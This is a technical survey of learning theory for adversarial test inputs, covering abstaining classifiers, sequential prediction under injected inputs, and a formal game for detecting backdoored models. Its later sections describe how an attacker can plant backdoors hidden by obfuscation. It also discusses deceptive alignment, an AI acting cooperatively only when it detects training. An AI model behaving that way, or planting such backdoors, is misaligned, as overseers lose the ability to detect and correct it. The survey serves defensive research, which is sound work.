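Without an attacker, the error of a classifier with no training errors shrinks roughly like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the attacker chooses the test distribution, the slower rate of sqrt(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes. They also show that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled training examples and a similar number of unlabelled test inputs. Because it needs so many test inputs, the method can't be used to judge a single suspicious input.

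The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on a share η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below sqrt(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

### What the attacker may know

The 5.9% bound applies to this order of moves. The learner trains h, and then n test inputs are drawn from P. The attacker sees these inputs, the training examples, f, h and the learner's code, and replaces any number of the test inputs with any others. The learner computes S only after this. Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can work out in advance which S each test set would produce, but the error bound covers every test set.

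Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the error on further inputs from Q when the attacker chooses Q knowing P, f and the algorithm, but not h or the training sample. These bounds are looser. With the same numbers, they allow about 20% errors on Q and 10% declined inputs from P.

Neither version covers an attacker who chooses inputs after the learner has fixed S. If h makes even one mistake inside S, the attacker can repeat that input and raise the error to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues tried such an attack on a classifier of handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing one pixel in each. These copies made up half of the test set.

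SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to decline without using test inputs, had an error rate of 76.8% under this attack, presumably on the copies alone. A simplified relative of Rejectron kept both rates low. It trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and declined any input that looked too much like a test input.

The error bound holds for every batch the attacker could send, so a defender can compute a new S for each batch and reuse the labelled sample. The alternative is a fixed rule that makes no errors inside S. This is easy for thresholds on a line, where the learner declines only between the highest training input with label 0 and the lowest with label 1. With 10,000 examples, that gap contains about 0.02% of P on average. Such a rule is much harder to learn in general. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning rectangles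 without errors inside S takes an exponential number of examples, even when P and Q are the same uniform distribution.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, achieve it for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees any test inputs. Suppose the true weight vector w and all inputs have length 1. The learner uses the requested labels to estimate w to within γ/3 and answers only when the estimated score is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value. The true score differs from the estimate by at most γ/3, so every answer is correct. The learner then rescales the inputs it has declined and repeats the process until it declines only a small share of P. An attacker gains nothing by choosing the test inputs after seeing the classifier, but the method requires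 someone to label the requested inputs.

Without such requests, linear classifiers pose a computational problem. Rejectron assumes that the learner can always find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Klivans and colleagues studied a seemingly easier task, in which the learner may reject the whole test set instead of single inputs. They proved that any efficient learner for this task can be turned into one that declines single inputs. If the learner rejects the set, it can distinguish a batch of m inputs drawn from Q from a batch drawn from P. Replacing the inputs from Q with inputs from P one at a time gives a weak test for a single input, which boosting then strengthens. An efficient learner for linear classifiers in either model would therefore give efficient algorithms for other problems that have long lacked them.

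### Inputs that arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) object that it is often unrealistic to expect the whole test set in advance. In each of the T rounds in their model, the attacker either injects an input of its choice or lets one be drawn at random from P. The learner answers or declines, then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but declining counts only on inputs drawn from P. The learner never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

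If the learner must answer every time, an attacker can force a mistake in every round, even for thresholds, by always choosing a point that the labels so far leave undecided. Goel and colleagues showed that a learner that can decline and knows P can keep the total of mistakes and wrongly declined inputs to order d² log T. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduced this bound to order d log T.

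Their learner keeps the set V of classifiers that are consistent with the labels revealed by its past mistakes. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the classifiers in V can label k fresh inputs from P in every possible way. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

Θ(V) = Σ β^k ρ_k(V), summed over k from 0 to d

For each new input, the algorithm computes what Θ would become under each of the two labels. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it declines. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. If that prediction is wrong, Θ takes the smaller value and so falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, the algorithm makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes, whatever the attacker does. The expected number of wrongly declined inputs is at most 2T/β.

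For d = 10, T = 100,000 and β = T, this means at most 400 mistakes and, on average, at most two wrongly declined inputs. For thresholds, Θ is 1 + βp, where p is the probability under P of the interval that could still contain the threshold. The learner declines only inputs inside this interval, and only once p is below 1/β. Until then it answers, because a mistake would shrink the interval considerably.

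If the learner does not know P, its expected total can be much higher. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner's expected total is at least of order √T. In the proof, the inputs come in blocks, each with its own distribution, and the learner cannot tell which block comes from P. It risks a mistake if it answers in any block, and it is penalised for declining in the block that comes from P.

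Blanchard and colleagues match this limit with a total of order √(dT) for any class of VC dimension d, provided the attacker chooses all injections in advance. An earlier algorithm, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), had a total of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The guarantee for linear classifiers on p features is much weaker against attackers who adapt to the learner's decisions. If the learner's mistakes are to grow no faster than √T, the bound on wrongly declined inputs is of order p⁵ √T log⁵ T. With 784 features, p⁵ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

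These results assume that some function in the class labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and adaptive attackers. Its learner uses pairs of classifiers that closely bracket a candidate from above and below, and answers only where the two agree. For linear classifiers and networks with threshold activations, it wrongly declines on the order of T^(2/3) inputs and makes at most about that many more mistakes than the best classifier in the class, ignoring logarithmic and class-dependent factors.

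### The backdoor game

In *Beyond Perturbations* the attacker fits inputs to a model. A backdoor attacker instead fits the model to an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and a function f from a class F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
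3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* in F that gives a different answer from f at x* but differs from f with probability at most ε on inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh input from D or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on more inputs from D, but has no clean copy for comparison. Having a particular input to judge makes the task easier than examining the model alone. Christiano and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser, Kim and co-authors showing that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone.

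The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the attacker could make the original and altered functions look alike. Suppose F is the set of functions that output 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks two points, a and b, at random from a huge set. It chooses the f that outputs 1 only at a, makes a the trigger, and chooses the f* that outputs 1 only at b. In both cases the defender sees a function that outputs 1 at one random point, along with another random input on which the function almost certainly outputs 0. The defender can barely do better than guessing, even though F has VC dimension 1 and f* differs from f at only two points.

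This strategy fails if the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. The trigger is then almost certainly a point where f outputs 0, so f* must output 1 there. If D is uniform, the defender can flag any input on which the function outputs 1.

### The threshold and the voting argument

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when dε goes to zero, where d is the VC dimension of F. Some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and no defender can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

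For linear classifiers on inputs with 784 features, the first formula guarantees 99% if the attacker changes the answer on fewer than about one input in 1.2 million. If the attacker may change it on 0.13% of inputs, no defender can guarantee better than 50%. The attacker can spread D over points that the class can label in every possible way, choose the labels at random, and flip the one at the trigger, which then looks as random as the others.

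The defence relearns the function from its own answers. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, labels them with the function it received, f*, and uses them to predict the answer at the input being checked. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with f*. With probability at most 1/5, a sample includes a point where f and f* differ. The other samples have the same labels f would give, so predictions from them usually match f at the trigger. As with bagging in robust PAC learning, the vote limits the influence of the few samples that contain altered answers.

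With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, each sample has 2,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time in the limit of many votes. It takes about 1,400 samples to keep the loss from using finitely many votes at or below 0.1%.

### Defenders with limited computing power

The predictor in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient PAC learner can replace it if ε is small enough, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can query a shared random function.

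Defence can also be much faster than learning. For decision trees with at most s leaves and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to count the variables the tree checks before it answers. If f and f* both answered x* after a few checks, they would disagree on too many inputs, because they would also disagree on every input with the same values for the checked variables. The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees, and a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in f. For s = 1,000 and 99% confidence, the defender flags any input that needs 17 or more variables, and the guarantee holds for ε below 10^(−10).

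For general circuits of polynomial size, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if f* differs from f on only one input. The attacker starts with a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. The altered circuit contains a version of the key that works everywhere except at the trigger, and separately stores the opposite answer for the trigger. The attacker then obfuscates the original and altered circuits so that no efficient defender can tell them apart. A defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger, so knowing how the model was built may make up for limited computing power.

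### Attacked data or a random trigger

Rejectron allows any attack distribution, but the defender must collect a large batch of attacked inputs before answering. Some attacks may also get through. With an error bound of 5.9%, up to 5,900 of 100,000 attacked inputs could succeed, which is no protection against an attacker who needs only one success. Rejectron therefore suits a platform that screens uploads in daily batches better than a system that must never carry out a harmful request.

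The backdoor defence can work on a single input and needs only inputs from D, not attacked data. But the predictors' low error rate is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one where the predictors usually fail, just as an attacker who knows S looks for a mistake inside it.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In that case, nothing ensures that the trigger is random. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying here because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for methods that inspect how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree defence does.

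Neither guarantee requires a perturbation set, which language models lack, but both depend on VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, Rejectron's bound falls below 1 only with about 53 million labelled examples and as many test inputs, and the backdoor guarantee is better than chance only if the attacker changes the answer on fewer than one input in 30 million.
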